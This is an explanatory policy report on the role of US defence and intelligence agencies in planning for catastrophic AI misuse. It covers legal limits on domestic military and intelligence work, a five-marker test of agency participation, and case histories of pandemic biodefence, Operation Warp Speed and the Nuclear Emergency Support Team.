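# The role of defence and intelligence agencies in governing catastrophic misuse of advanced AI

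## What active participation means, and which agencies are involved

Catastrophic misuse of AI is the deliberate use of an AI system by people to cause mass casualties or damage on a comparable scale. The standard example is a small group that grows a dangerous virus with a model's help and releases it. The main concern is frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, because they combine wide technical knowledge with many users. Governments that plan for such misuse usually list their defence and intelligence agencies among the participants. A listed agency may run a staffed programme or may only send an official to two meetings a year, so anyone who relies on the plan needs to know what each agency actually does.

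The agencies involved are defence ministries, armed forces, foreign, signals and military intelligence services, and the bodies that coordinate them. In the United States the largest is the Department of Defense, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025. It includes the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) is separate from the department, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) coordinates the intelligence agencies. Britain's Ministry of Defence, MI6 and GCHQ are close counterparts of the Department of Defense, the CIA and the NSA. The European Union leaves most defence and intelligence work to its member states.

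The line between intelligence agencies and civilian government is not always clear. The White House's *Executive Order 12333* (1981, amended 2008), which sets the basic rules for US intelligence, lists fifteen elements of the "Intelligence Community", and several are offices within civilian departments such as Energy, State, Treasury and Homeland Security. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) also has intelligence elements, but it counts as civilian here because it is primarily a law-enforcement agency. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's model-testing body, also count as civilian.

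### Misuse, accidents and loss of control

The definition excludes malfunctions and systemic risks, which are often discussed alongside catastrophic misuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert panel's survey of the evidence, sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into these two categories and malicious use, according to the summary by IISD, a sustainable-development institute. Malfunctions include ordinary unreliability and a possible loss of control, in which a system acts against its operators' wishes. Systemic risks include effects on jobs and on human autonomy. Catastrophic misuse is the most severe form of malicious use, which also includes ordinary crime and manipulation.

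The distinction affects who can help. Misuse involves a person or group with a purpose, and intelligence services exist to find such people. The weapon is often one that some part of the armed forces has studied for decades. When a model fails by itself, there is no plot to uncover, and the engineers who built it are probably better placed to act than an intelligence service. Some cases are hard to classify. A criminal might set an AI agent to attack one company, and the agent might go on to cripple a hundred hospitals. Because the criminal did not intend the mass damage, the case falls outside the definition, even though the emergency response would be much the same.

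Most discussion of catastrophic misuse concerns biological weapons, chemical weapons, nuclear weapons and cyberattacks. In 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons, according to the press release in AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. That result is weaker evidence than a finding that the models do help. Models can also write laboratory instructions and troubleshoot procedures for chemical threats, but the law blog Inside Privacy notes that the report's panel was substantially uncertain how much danger this adds, given the practical barriers to making a weapon. The evidence on cyberattacks is firmer. Criminals already use general-purpose AI in attacks, according to AAP, and one AI agent ranked in the top 5% of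 teams at a large hacking contest in 2025. IISD's list of malicious uses omits nuclear weapons, and anyone building one would still need enriched uranium or plutonium, which no model supplies. The panel published its report in February 2026, and developers have released stronger models since, so its findings are better read as a minimum.

### What the agencies have that civilian bodies lack

Testing whether a model gives useful advice on building a nuclear device requires knowing what useful advice looks like, and governments keep that knowledge classified. The same is true of parts of chemical and biological weapons work. A tester without a security clearance can check whether a model refuses a question but cannot always check whether its answer is right. In the United States, the Department of Energy holds much of the nuclear knowledge, and Executive Order 12333 directs the energy secretary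 to provide scientific and technical expertise to the intelligence agencies. A taskforce called TRAINS now brings together CAISI's testers and several of the agencies that have such knowledge.

Foreign intelligence would be the hardest capability for civilian bodies to build themselves. Health departments don't run informants abroad or intercept foreign messages. The order calls for special emphasis on detecting and countering terrorism and the development, possession, proliferation or use of weapons of mass destruction. If a group overseas set out to misuse a model, an intelligence service might learn of it before anyone else in government. However, the developer holds the record of what its users typed, which no agency has by default.

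Tests that draw on classified knowledge also have to run on computers cleared to hold it. The NSA has a central role in securing those computers. *Trump signs new order establishing cyberscruity principles for US national security systems* (Hernandez, 2026) reports that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 made the NSA's director head of the committee that issues binding security directives for government systems handling classified information.

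Finally, armed forces have many trained people who can deploy at short notice. The *Defense Primer* (2025) from the Congressional Research Service, the research staff of the US Congress, lists transporting supplies, clearing or building roads, controlling traffic and conducting surveillance as common domestic tasks. Because most of these tasks would come after an attack, they are a much stronger reason to include the military in a response plan than to give it a say in which models a developer may release.

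### Soldiers and domestic law enforcement

The best-known US legal limit on what soldiers may do inside the country is the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878. The U.S. Code's *Use of Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force, and Space Force* (2021), which contains the Act, makes it a crime to use any of those five services "as a posse comitatus or otherwise to execute the laws", unless the Constitution or Congress expressly permits it. A posse comitatus was a group of people a sheriff could call up to suppress lawlessness in a county. The penalty is a fine, up to two years in prison, or both. Courts have generally taken the Act to forbid soldiers from carrying out searches, seizures and arrests. It does not apply to the Coast Guard, and it rarely applies to the National Guard, whose members usually answer to a state governor. Guard troops become subject to it when the president calls them into federal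 service.

Congress has made many exceptions to the Posse Comitatus Act by passing statutes that let the military execute the law in certain circumstances. The Brennan Center, which campaigns to cut the number of exceptions, counts 26 in *The Posse Comitatus Act, Explained*. The most important is the Insurrection Act, which lets the president use troops to suppress a rebellion or enforce federal law, in some circumstances without the state government's consent. The Congressional Research Service's *The Posse Comitatus Act and Related Matters* found only a handful of known prosecutions under the Posse Comitatus Act and attributed compliance mainly to military self-restraint.

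Judges have recently narrowed one legal route for deploying troops in US cities. In June 2025 President Trump took command of 4,000 California National Guard soldiers during protests over immigration enforcement, using a little-used statute separate from the Insurrection Act. In December 2025 the Supreme Court refused to let him use the same statute in Chicago while litigation continued. According to News From The States, the justices reasoned that he may federalize the Guard under it only to enforce laws that the regular military may legally enforce. On 23 October 2026 a federal appeals court ruled two to one that the California order had exceeded his statutory authority, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *9th Circuit blocks path for Trump to again deploy national guard* (2026). Legal scholars cited by Just Security see two routes still open, the Insurrection Act and a claim of inherent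 constitutional power, though the Supreme Court's reasoning makes both harder to use. A president who wanted soldiers to police a city after an AI-assisted attack would probably need the Insurrection Act or a statute written for that kind of emergency.

Congress passed one such statute in 1996 for chemical and biological weapons, and in 2011 extended it to all weapons of mass destruction. Under section 282 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, the attorney general may ask the defence secretary for help in enforcing the criminal laws against these weapons. The two must agree that there is an emergency in which civilian expertise is not readily available, the military's special skills are necessary, and law enforcement would suffer seriously without them. The defence secretary must also find that helping will not harm military preparedness. Soldiers may then monitor, contain, disable or dispose of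 the weapon. They may not make arrests, search for evidence or collect intelligence for the police. The main exception is when life is in immediate danger and civilian officers cannot act. The statute covers offences involving biological, chemical and other physical weapons. A purely digital attack seems to fall outside it, so the clearest legal basis for military help covers three of the four routes.

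These limits matter less for planning than people often suppose. An officer who tests a model, writes a threat assessment or takes part in an exercise is not executing the laws, so the Posse Comitatus Act is no reason for a defence ministry to avoid that work.

### Lead and supporting agencies

Every emergency plan needs a lead agency, which is responsible for the plan or the response. Supporting agencies help when the lead agency asks. The US military normally has a supporting role in domestic emergencies, under an arrangement called defense support of civil authorities.

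The usual start is a request from a state or a federal agency. The Department of Defense then asks, as the Congressional Research Service sets out,

- whether the help is legal;
- whether it could involve lethal force by or against its personnel;
- how dangerous it is for them;
- what it costs and who pays;
- whether it lies within the department's interest and ability;
- how it affects readiness for the department's main mission.

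The president or the defence secretary can also order help directly. A local commander who receives an urgent request may act at once to save lives, prevent suffering or limit great property damage, but must reassess the need within 72 hours. The department expects to be reimbursed for this support, though it can sometimes waive repayment.

The Department of Defense takes over the lead if an event counts as homeland defence, meaning military protection of US territory, people or critical infrastructure against a threat or aggression. Under military doctrine, the president decides whether an event qualifies. Either a health agency or the Department of Defense might therefore lead the response to an engineered virus, depending largely on who the president believes released it. This is awkward for AI misuse, because the attacker may stay unidentified for weeks.

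Whether an agency leads or supports does not determine how much work it does. US military support for domestic incidents is a mixed case. The Defense Department keeps no units specifically for this support and receives no direct appropriation for it, drawing instead on forces trained and equipped for war. But it takes part in planning for domestic incidents and includes support for them in its exercises. In a 2019 audit, the department's inspector general concluded that military help was critical to disaster response, but could not say whether the department's preparations would improve that help.

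### Intelligence work inside the country

Intelligence agencies face different rules, which restrict their work on AI more tightly. Executive Order 12333 lets them collect, keep or share information about "United States persons" only under procedures that the attorney general has approved. The term covers citizens, permanent residents and most companies incorporated in the United States, including the main American AI developers. The FBI collects most foreign intelligence on US soil. Other agencies may collect some there when the intelligence is significant, but never to learn about the domestic activities of United States persons.

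The order also requires agencies to use the least intrusive technique feasible. It bars the CIA from electronic surveillance inside the country, except for training, testing and countermeasures against hostile surveillance. With narrow exceptions, the FBI is the only intelligence agency that may carry out physical searches without consent or physically follow a United States person inside the country. An intelligence officer may secretly join an American organisation on an agency's behalf only if approved procedures allow it and the agency's head, or a designee, judges it essential to a lawful purpose.

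If an American in Ohio with no foreign connection asks a chatbot about nerve agents, the NSA has no general authority to monitor the conversation, though the developer may notice it and the FBI may investigate. The NSA can still help, because the order allows intelligence agencies to lend equipment, technical knowledge and expert staff to any federal department, and to local police when lives are in danger. The lending agency's general counsel must approve each loan of experts. Agencies may also collect information with the consent of the person or company, so a developer that volunteers its model for testing removes much of the legal difficulty. The law therefore makes it easier for these agencies to test models and watch foreign actors than to watch American users.

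### The five markers

The legal limits on an agency and its place on an organisation chart don't show how much it does. The following test, which is this report's own and has no official standing, uses five kinds of evidence.

- Duty: a law, order or plan gives the agency a specific task. An instruction to consult it "as appropriate" does not qualify.
- Resources: the agency has staff or money set aside for the task. People who would be available if nothing else came up do not count.
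- Product: the agency makes something of its own, such as a threat assessment, a test, a detector or a set of instructions.
- Rehearsal: its people practise the task, in the field or in a tabletop exercise, where officials talk through their decisions in an invented emergency.
- Influence: a decision came out differently because of what the agency contributed.

An agency that meets at least three of these markers is an active participant, and one that meets fewer is a nominal participant. The count is crude, since influence probably matters more than any other marker. Influence is also the hardest to prove, because officials seldom record whose advice changed their minds.

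In an invented country, the interior ministry leads the response plan for an attack in which criminals use a model to make a nerve agent. The plan gives the army's chemical laboratory a duty to identify the substance within twelve hours of receiving a sample. The laboratory has no dedicated staff or budget for this and would have to take two chemists off other work. It wrote the sampling guide that fire crews carry, and last spring it took part in a tabletop exercise. The interior ministry set the evacuation distances before the laboratory's comments arrived and did not change them afterwards. The laboratory scores three out of five, for duty, product and rehearsal, and so narrowly counts as active. The country's foreign intelligence service, which sits on the plan's steering group and has sent a note-taker to two meetings, scores zero.

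That zero might be wrong, because the intelligence service may have a team following the chemical trade abroad, with a budget and weekly reports that no outsider sees. Secrecy hides some markers more than others, since duties often appear in published laws and orders while staff numbers, products and exercises are easy to classify. For example, the US executive order of June 2026 on frontier AI publicly requires the NSA, CISA and the Treasury to build a process for measuring the cyber capabilities of models and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Shifts US AI Policy Toward National Security*. The process is classified, so an outsider cannot judge the quality of the product or confirm from the order alone that the product exists.

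Secrecy therefore makes agencies look less active than they are, but it can also conceal inactivity, so a lack of public records doesn't show whether an agency is active. For an agency that works largely in secret, "unknown" is the fair entry for any marker without public evidence. Audits, budget documents, testimony to legislatures and declassified files can sometimes settle the question years later. AI has had only a few years to produce such records, compared with decades for older fields such as biological defence and encryption.

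## Planning for pandemics and biological attack in the United States

Biological defence has a much longer public record than AI does, partly because the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has examined it repeatedly since 2006. The departments responsible for biological defence would also respond to a virus released by someone who had used an AI model, so their record is directly relevant to catastrophic misuse of AI.

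The Department of Defense planned a good deal for outbreaks before Covid-19, but mainly to protect its own forces. In 2020 army officers ran much of the American vaccine programme, only a few years after auditors had found that the department had not rehearsed a pandemic with the civilian departments it was supposed to support. The largest task the department took on that year, buying vaccines for the whole country, was well outside its usual supporting role.

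### Duties and plans before 2020

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) leads the federal medical response to an outbreak, whether the cause is natural or deliberate. The Department of Homeland Security coordinates the wider emergency response, largely through the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). The Department of Defense supports both departments. Its tasks, according to GAO's *Defense Civil Support* (2017), include evacuating patients, staffing casualty stations, providing food and water, controlling mosquitoes and helping to identify the dead.

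Some lists that include the Department of Defense are less specific than this. A White House guide to the early stages of an outbreak, written in 2016 and republished as *Pandemic Playbook* (2021), lists the department and the intelligence agencies, along with the Departments of Labor and Transportation, among the bodies that should attend regular meetings, but an invitation to a meeting satisfies none of the five markers.

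The military's own plans went much further. In 2013 the Defense Department issued a global campaign plan for pandemic influenza and other infectious diseases. Northern Command, the headquarters responsible for defending the US homeland, was to align every other command's plan with it. By the 2017 audit, all six regional commands had their own plans. Pacific Command's plan divided its response into six phases, from helping foreign militaries to returning troops to their normal posts. The command would help American civilian authorities only after it had identified the disease and taken steps to protect its own people.

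This order of priorities reflected the planners' assumption that 40% of personnel might be absent at the height of a severe pandemic. Northern Command would then put the defence of the country first, since nobody else can do that, and would have fewer people to lend to hospitals and state governments. A large war overseas could also leave it with fewer people to lend.

GAO found that neither HHS nor Homeland Security had planned for a pandemic in which the military could offer little help. HHS officials replied that they could not know in advance what resources a particular outbreak would require. Planners cannot predict exact quantities, but they can still decide who will move medical supplies if the military cannot. Defence officials thought the civilian departments might be expecting more than the military could deliver. They believed its most useful contribution would be transport and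 logistics, such as distributing medical supplies.

Some of these problems dated back to at least 2007, when GAO's *Influenza Pandemic* concluded that the regional commands needed more clearly defined roles and resources for a pandemic. The department clarified the roles over the following years, but in 2017 it still had no budget for helping civilians.

Besides planning, the department belonged to a group, led by HHS, that coordinates the development of vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests against biological threats. HHS officials told GAO that this collaboration had helped to develop and distribute tests and vaccines for the 2009 influenza pandemic and antibody treatments for the Ebola epidemic of 2014–15. During the Zika outbreak of 2016, at least 13 military laboratories were equipped to test human samples for the virus, and military researchers were working on vaccines. The department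 had no dedicated Zika budget but found about $2 million to extend its laboratories' surveillance of the virus. These laboratories are probably the clearest example from before 2020 of a military resource that civilians could use.

### Exercises and what followed from them

Federal agencies often rehearsed their response to outbreaks. GAO's *Biodefense* (2021) counted 74 exercises between 2009 and 2019 that involved at least one of four departments (Defense, HHS, Homeland Security and Agriculture) and another federal body. Of the 71 whose scenario GAO could identify, 24 simulated an attack, 22 natural influenza, and 13 some other natural human disease. The other 12 concerned animals or plants. The total overstates the military's activity, because an exercise could be counted even if no defence official took part.

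The exercises the military did run tended to simulate deliberate attacks. In July 2015 Northern Command held one called Vista Express, in which more than 80 people from 29 organisations worked through a weaponised anthrax attack. A Defense Department report on an anthrax exercise from the same year concluded that the government as a whole lacked the surge capacity to respond to a biological attack. It also called for exercises with a fuller range of federal, state and local partners.

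Anthrax is a poor stand-in for a pandemic, however, because it hardly ever spreads from person to person. The rest of the country can send help to a city attacked with anthrax, but in a pandemic every state needs help at about the same time, and many of the soldiers who might provide it are ill. GAO found that the Department of Defense had not rehearsed a pandemic scenario with HHS and Homeland Security. Defence officials thought it would be useful to rehearse one in which the department could offer little or no help.

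GAO therefore recommended in 2017 that Defense, HHS and FEMA each use their existing contacts to prepare for limited military help. All three agreed, and GAO later closed the recommendations as implemented. The Department of Defense did the most concrete work. On 23 May 2017 it hosted Hidden Peril V, a tabletop exercise that tested the response to an influenza pandemic, including what HHS and FEMA would do if military support ran short. The June report on the exercise found that HHS and FEMA had to sort out their overlapping leadership roles, and that HHS needed to work with Congress to get emergency money faster.

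There is less evidence of action by the civilian agencies. GAO closed its recommendation to HHS partly because the department was helping to draft a national biodefence strategy, which was not specific to pandemics. It closed FEMA's because the agency was continuing to work with the other departments. GAO has since credited all three with updating their pandemic plans and adding scenarios in which military support is limited, but the recommendations it counts as "implemented" still involved very different amounts of work.

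Two years after Hidden Peril V, HHS led a much larger rehearsal called Crimson Contagion, a series of three exercises in 2019. The main one ran from 13 to 16 August. The scenario was a new strain of H7N9 bird flu that began in China and spread quickly between people around the world and across the United States. The Department of Defense was one of many federal participants.

The main failures in Crimson Contagion were civilian. GAO reports that federal agencies were confused about who was leading which parts of the response. The existing plans were not clear enough about how the government should organise itself when HHS was in charge. HHS's regional staff lacked clear guidance on sharing information with the states, and the states did not know which channels to use for their requests. Officials at HHS and FEMA later told GAO that Covid-19 had arrived before they could correct these faults.

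HHS had never rehearsed bringing Americans home from abroad during an outbreak, a gap that Crimson Contagion missed and the pandemic quickly exposed. When the first flight from Wuhan landed in January 2020, staff from different parts of HHS were unsure who was in charge at the quarantine facility, which was on a military base in California. The Department of Defense supplied the site but did not control what happened to the people staying there.

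The Department of Defense's experience shows how hard it is for a supporting agency to gain influence through exercises. A military exercise in 2017 found confusion between HHS and FEMA about leadership. HHS's own exercise found confusion about leadership again in 2019, and state and FEMA officials described similar trouble in the first months of Covid-19. The Department of Defense could point out the problem, but only the civilian departments or the White House could resolve it.

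The 2021 audit examined 19 reports written after exercises and real outbreaks, and found 155 problems that involved more than one department. Of these, 54 concerned coordinating operations and resources, and 52 concerned handling information. The same kinds of problem recurred throughout the decade. The auditors could obtain detailed documents for only 42 of the 74 exercises. For the rest, agencies said that nobody had written a report, that they could not find one, or that they had no authority to release it.

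GAO made four recommendations to each of the four departments, including Defense. Among other things, it asked them to agree on which capabilities most needed rehearsing and to monitor exercise results together. The departments generally concurred. In a later overview, GAO found that they still did not routinely monitor the results together.

By the five markers, the Department of Defense narrowly counts as an active participant in planning before 2020. It had specific duties, produced plans and laboratory tests, and rehearsed. But it had no money set aside for helping civilians, and there is little sign that its planning changed what the lead agencies did.

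### The 2018 biodefence strategy

The department also had a part in the national strategy meant to fix the coordination problem. Congress had instructed Defense, HHS, Homeland Security and Agriculture to write the strategy, and the White House issued it in September 2018. It was the first to cover natural, accidental and deliberate threats together, and it listed more than 240 activities. The defence secretary joined a steering committee chaired by the health secretary. A Biodefense Coordination Team, with staff from many agencies including ODNI, sat under the committee.

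The committee was short of authority and staff. GAO's *National Biodefense Strategy* (2020) drew on interviews with officials at the eight agencies on the committee. Officials at four agencies were reluctant to move resources from their core missions to needs the group identified, and officials at only one thought the governing bodies were well placed to assign new responsibilities. Some agencies could not spare a full-time person for the coordination team, and HHS asked Congress for $5 million to support the work but did not receive it. GAO did not name the reluctant agencies, so the Department of Defense may or may not have been among them.

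All four recommendations in the 2020 report went to HHS. The coordination team carried out one in August 2020, when it adopted a written method for choosing priorities that included a weighted vote. GAO closed the other three as no longer valid because the White House had taken over leadership under a new strategy in October 2022 and the coordination team no longer existed. Two of these concerned how to analyse the information that agencies had submitted and how to staff the team. HHS surveys in 2019 and 2020 had found that many member agencies did not feel adequately staffed for the team's work.

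Helping to write the strategy was a more substantive role than sitting on the steering committee, because the committee had no clear way to make its members change how they spent money.

### Operation Warp Speed

The military's first contributions to the Covid-19 response were mixed. The hospital ship *Comfort*, which has about 1,000 beds, reached New York on 30 March 2020 and treated only 182 patients before it left a month later. The military's help with purchasing was less visible but probably more useful. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2024) reports that HHS used agreements with the Department of Defense to acquire protective equipment and testing supplies. HHS officials told GAO that no agency had ever refused an HHS request to work together.

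Operation Warp Speed, which the White House announced on 15 May 2020, was far larger. It was a joint programme of HHS and the Department of Defense to develop, manufacture and distribute Covid-19 vaccines. It aimed to have 300 million doses of a safe and effective vaccine, with the first available by January 2021. At the launch HHS said Congress had already directed almost $10 billion to the effort. Most of the money for vaccines came from HHS, so the military contributed people and methods rather than a large budget.

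The command arrangements gave the defence department something closer to a shared lead than its usual supporting role. Moncef Slaoui, a former pharmaceutical executive, was the scientific head. General Gustave Perna, who had run the army's supply and maintenance organisation, became chief operating officer, and dozens of officers worked under him. Both answered to the health and defence secretaries.

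The programme backed six vaccine candidates that used different technologies, because nobody knew which would work. It paid companies to build up manufacturing during trials. Normally a company waits for good trial results before spending heavily on production, because the money is wasted if the vaccine fails. The government took on much of that risk to save several months.

Army contracting offices negotiated and signed many of the agreements on HHS's behalf. They had experience with other transaction agreements, a flexible type of contract exempt from many federal purchasing rules. In July 2020 the government agreed to pay Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses, with payment due only if regulators authorised the vaccine and the company delivered it. In August it agreed to pay Moderna up to $1.525 billion for another 100 million. The flexible contracts saved time, though critics objected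 that they gave the public weaker protections than ordinary contracts would have.

Distribution most resembled ordinary military logistics. Perna's staff worked out how many doses each state would receive, roughly in proportion to its adult population, and tracked the supply with purpose-built software. The states then chose where the doses should go. Private companies transported nearly all of them. Pfizer shipped its own vaccine in special cold containers, while the distributor McKesson handled Moderna's and packed kits of needles and syringes. The first trucks left a Pfizer plant in Michigan on 13 December 2020, two days after regulators authorised the vaccine.

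Planning was weakest at the point where doses left federal control. In September 2020 GAO recommended that HHS, with the Department of Defense's support, set a time frame for a national plan to distribute and administer vaccines. GAO records that the Department of Defense partly agreed, HHS took no position, and the two had released initial planning documents by November. Officials had hoped to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of the year, but only about 2.8 million had received a first dose by 30 December. Perna had already apologised to state governors for promising more doses in the second week than he could release.

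The results were still impressive, since vaccines had usually taken years to develop. It is harder to say how much of the credit belongs to the military, because scientists had been working on the underlying technology for years and Pfizer developed its vaccine without federal research money. The case for the military's contribution is strongest for purchasing and initial distribution. HHS had never had to do either at that scale or speed, and the army could assign experienced contracting staff within weeks.

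Little in the planning record pointed to this role. The 2017 audit had warned that the Department of Defense might need HHS's help to buy and distribute vaccines for its own people. In 2020 the department instead helped HHS buy and distribute them. Defence officials had correctly predicted that logistics would be their most valuable contribution, but the government had to create the command structure, the contracts and the distribution system during the emergency.

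The military's role in Warp Speed was clearly active by the five markers. It had a defined duty and assigned staff, drew up contracts and delivery plans, and influenced what the government bought and where the doses went. The arrangement was temporary. The Biden administration dropped the name in 2021, and the military handed its remaining work to HHS around the end of that year.

An AI-assisted attack might leave less time for this kind of improvisation. The first vaccine doses shipped almost a year after China reported the outbreak and seven months after Warp Speed began. An attacker might also release a pathogen for which scientists had done much less preparatory work than for coronaviruses.

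### The 2023 review and the military's own priorities

In August 2023 the Department of Defense published its first *Biodefense Posture Review*, which drew on the experience of Covid-19. The review called for earlier warning, better-prepared forces, faster response and closer coordination. The department also set up a Biodefense Council of senior officials to bring together work that had been spread across many offices. The review lends some support to the view that the military had planned poorly, since leaders satisfied with the earlier planning would have had little reason to make these changes.

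The review mainly concerns whether American forces could keep fighting after a biological attack or during a pandemic, and it does not support the view that the military plans little. The Department of Defense spends more than $1 billion a year on its chemical and biological defence programme, which pays for protective suits, detectors, vaccines and treatments for troops.

A treatment developed for soldiers can later protect civilians too, as the Ebola work suggests. The department also supports GUIDE, a programme in which its specialists and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory use machine learning and supercomputers to design antibodies. The aim is to have a treatment ready sooner when a new pathogen appears. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the department's specialist body for weapons of mass destruction, funds related research and helps foreign laboratories secure dangerous pathogens.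 This work could limit the damage from an attack or make one harder to carry out, but it is separate from testing whether an AI model would help an attacker.

A new council can improve coordination within the Department of Defense without changing the support civilian agencies can count on from it in an emergency. The better test of the 2023 reforms is whether the department, HHS and FEMA now hold regular joint pandemic exercises and fix the problems they find.

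### Medical intelligence and the 2025 reorganisation

The National Center for Medical Intelligence, part of the Defense Intelligence Agency, is the main US intelligence body that specialises in disease. Its dedicated staff at Fort Detrick in Maryland are responsible for tracking outbreaks, foreign health systems and developments in biotechnology. They produce their own analysis, chiefly to protect American forces abroad, though other parts of the government also receive it.

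The centre's early warnings about Covid-19 are disputed. In April 2020 ABC News reported that the centre had described a dangerous outbreak in Wuhan in an intelligence report as early as November 2019. The centre's director took the unusual step of publicly denying that any such report existed. Newsweek reported a later and more plausible warning, dated 25 February 2020, in which the centre judged that a pandemic was imminent. That was about two weeks before the World Health Organization described Covid-19 as a pandemic on 11 March, but more than three weeks after HHS declared a public health emergency.

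The February warning would have been useful, but the public record does not show that it changed a decision. Part of the problem lay outside the intelligence agencies. In October 2017 GAO found that the federal government had no way to use threat information to direct resources and set budget priorities for biodefence across all agencies. GAO hoped that the coming national strategy might provide one. The strategy gave ODNI a place on the coordination team, but that team had no clear power over budgets.

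Covid-19 is also only a partial test of what intelligence can contribute. Doctors and public health officials are often the first to notice a natural outbreak, and secret sources may add little to what they report. A deliberate attack would give intelligence services more to find, because the attackers would have to recruit helpers and obtain materials.

The National Counterproliferation and Biosecurity Center within ODNI coordinated intelligence of this kind as one of its jobs. The centre began by tracking the spread of weapons of mass destruction and later took on biological threats more generally. On 20 August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, announced a reorganisation that would cut ODNI's staff by more than 40% and save over $700 million a year. Other parts of ODNI would absorb the centre's core functions.

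Gabbard argued that the centre duplicated work done elsewhere. This is partly true, since the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency have their own specialists, whom the reorganisation did not abolish. But coordinating intelligence is a different job from collecting it. A separate centre gives health officials one obvious place to take questions about biological threats, with staff whose main job is to answer them. Once that work moves into a larger office, it has to compete with the office's other priorities.

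ODNI may therefore still be responsible for coordinating intelligence on biological threats, but with fewer dedicated staff. It does not publish enough about its staffing or products to confirm this, so the resources, output and influence of this work since the reorganisation are unknown.

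## Preparing for nuclear terrorism in the United States

Nuclear terrorism is the use or threatened use of a nuclear explosive by a group or individual rather than a state. Planners usually include the "dirty bomb", which scatters radioactive material with ordinary explosives and would probably kill far fewer people. The United States has kept a team ready to find and disable such devices since the mid-1970s. It did not have a comprehensive biodefence strategy until more than forty years later.

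Most of the team's expertise comes from the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons. These laboratories belong to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that maintains the country's warheads and has more recently tested AI models for nuclear knowledge. This report treats the NNSA as civilian because it is outside the Department of Defense, although military officers have often held senior posts in the weapons programme. The armed forces and intelligence agencies have narrower tasks in this field.

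### How the Nuclear Emergency Support Team began

In May 1974 the FBI received a letter that threatened to set off a nuclear bomb in Boston unless the sender was paid $200,000. William Chambers, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, had to assemble a group of scientists to look for the bomb. *The Nuclear Emergency Search Team, 1974-1996* (Richelson, 2009), a collection of declassified documents, describes the response as rushed and improvised. In a memo that November, Major General Ernest Graves of the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the weapons laboratories, made its Nevada office responsible for finding stolen nuclear material and responding to bomb threats. The office set up the Nuclear Emergency Search Team (NEST), which was renamed the Nuclear Emergency Support Team in 2002. The National Nuclear Security Administration's official anniversary history credits President Ford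 with founding the team, but Graves's memo is better evidence of who gave the order.

The government did not acknowledge NEST until 1977, when officials concluded that the team would have to work with local police and politicians and could not stay secret.

Members kept their ordinary jobs in weapons design, diagnostics and other areas, took part in exercises, and agreed to deploy in a crisis. The American Nuclear Society's *NPR highlights Nuclear Emergency Support Team* describes much the same arrangement today. Part-time staff are a borderline case for the resources marker, but NEST meets it because these people have committed in advance and the team owns specialised equipment. It also keeps response teams on call around the clock at several places in the country, according to Reed, a physicist who has written about the team's history.

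Between 1974 and 1996 NEST evaluated more than 100 nuclear extortion threats and incidents, and only about a dozen required it to deploy. By 1996 it could send up to 600 people and over 150 tons of equipment, yet it had never sent more than 45 people to a real incident. Exercises are therefore the only evidence of how a full deployment would go.

### From a threat message to a disabled device

The FBI leads the response to a nuclear threat inside the United States and investigates whoever made it. The Departments of State, Energy and Defense agreed in 1982 that State would lead the response to incidents abroad. The host country must request or accept American help.

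Specialists first judge whether the threat is credible. In NEST's early decades, the group that did this had its headquarters at Lawrence Livermore, another weapons laboratory. In January 1979, for example, an employee took some low-enriched uranium from a General Electric plant in Wilmington, North Carolina, and threatened to send samples to newspapers and activists unless he was paid. Low-enriched uranium cannot fuel a bomb without much further processing. Murray Miron, a psycholinguist who advised NEST, studied the extortion letter for clues about its writer. The specialists often concluded that NEST did not need to deploy. Their judgement settled whether a search took place, which is unusually clear evidence of influence.

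If the threat seems credible, NEST searches for the weapon. In November 1975, an extortionist signing himself "Fision" told the Union Oil company that he had hidden a 20-kiloton bomb, about as powerful as the one dropped on Nagasaki, on its property around Los Angeles. NEST searched the company's sites and found nothing, and the extortionist went to prison after an FBI investigation. Search teams use detectors that pick up radiation from nuclear material. In 1978, Los Alamos scientists designed one that fitted in a suitcase and worked in any vehicle.

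Radiation detectors have a short range, and smugglers can shield the material. Highly enriched uranium is especially hard to find because it gives off little radiation. Searching a whole city would therefore probably fail unless someone could narrow down the area first. In *Nuclear Detection*, his testimony to the Senate for GAO, Maurer (2008) noted that most known seizures of weapons-usable material had come from police investigations rather than detectors at borders.

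Disabling the device is mainly a job for bomb-disposal specialists from the FBI or the armed forces. NEST's scientists support them by working out what is inside the device and advising how it might react to each method of attack. The NNSA's *Nuclear Emergency Support Team (NEST)/Radiological Assistance Program (RAP) Overview Briefing* (2024) likewise says that NEST "supports WMD defeat operations".

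If armed terrorists are guarding the device, someone has to get past them before anyone can reach it. In a 1986 exercise called Mighty Derringer, Delta Force, an army special operations unit, did this by assaulting a terrorist cell in an invented country named Montrev. This detail comes from *Mighty Derringer* (ohomen171, 2012), a blogger's repost of a summary of declassified files, so it needs some caution.

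Soldiers would have more legal authority in a domestic nuclear emergency than in a chemical or biological one. Section 831 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, which covers crimes involving nuclear material, lets the attorney general request military help in an emergency, and that help may include arrests and searches. The corresponding statute for other weapons of mass destruction generally forbids both.

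The last step is to trace where the material came from, which is called nuclear forensics. The chemical and isotopic make-up of uranium or plutonium can narrow down where it was made. Laboratory scientists measure the samples, the FBI handles them as criminal evidence, and intelligence agencies compare the results with what they know about foreign nuclear programmes. If the bomb had exploded, the military would help collect the debris.

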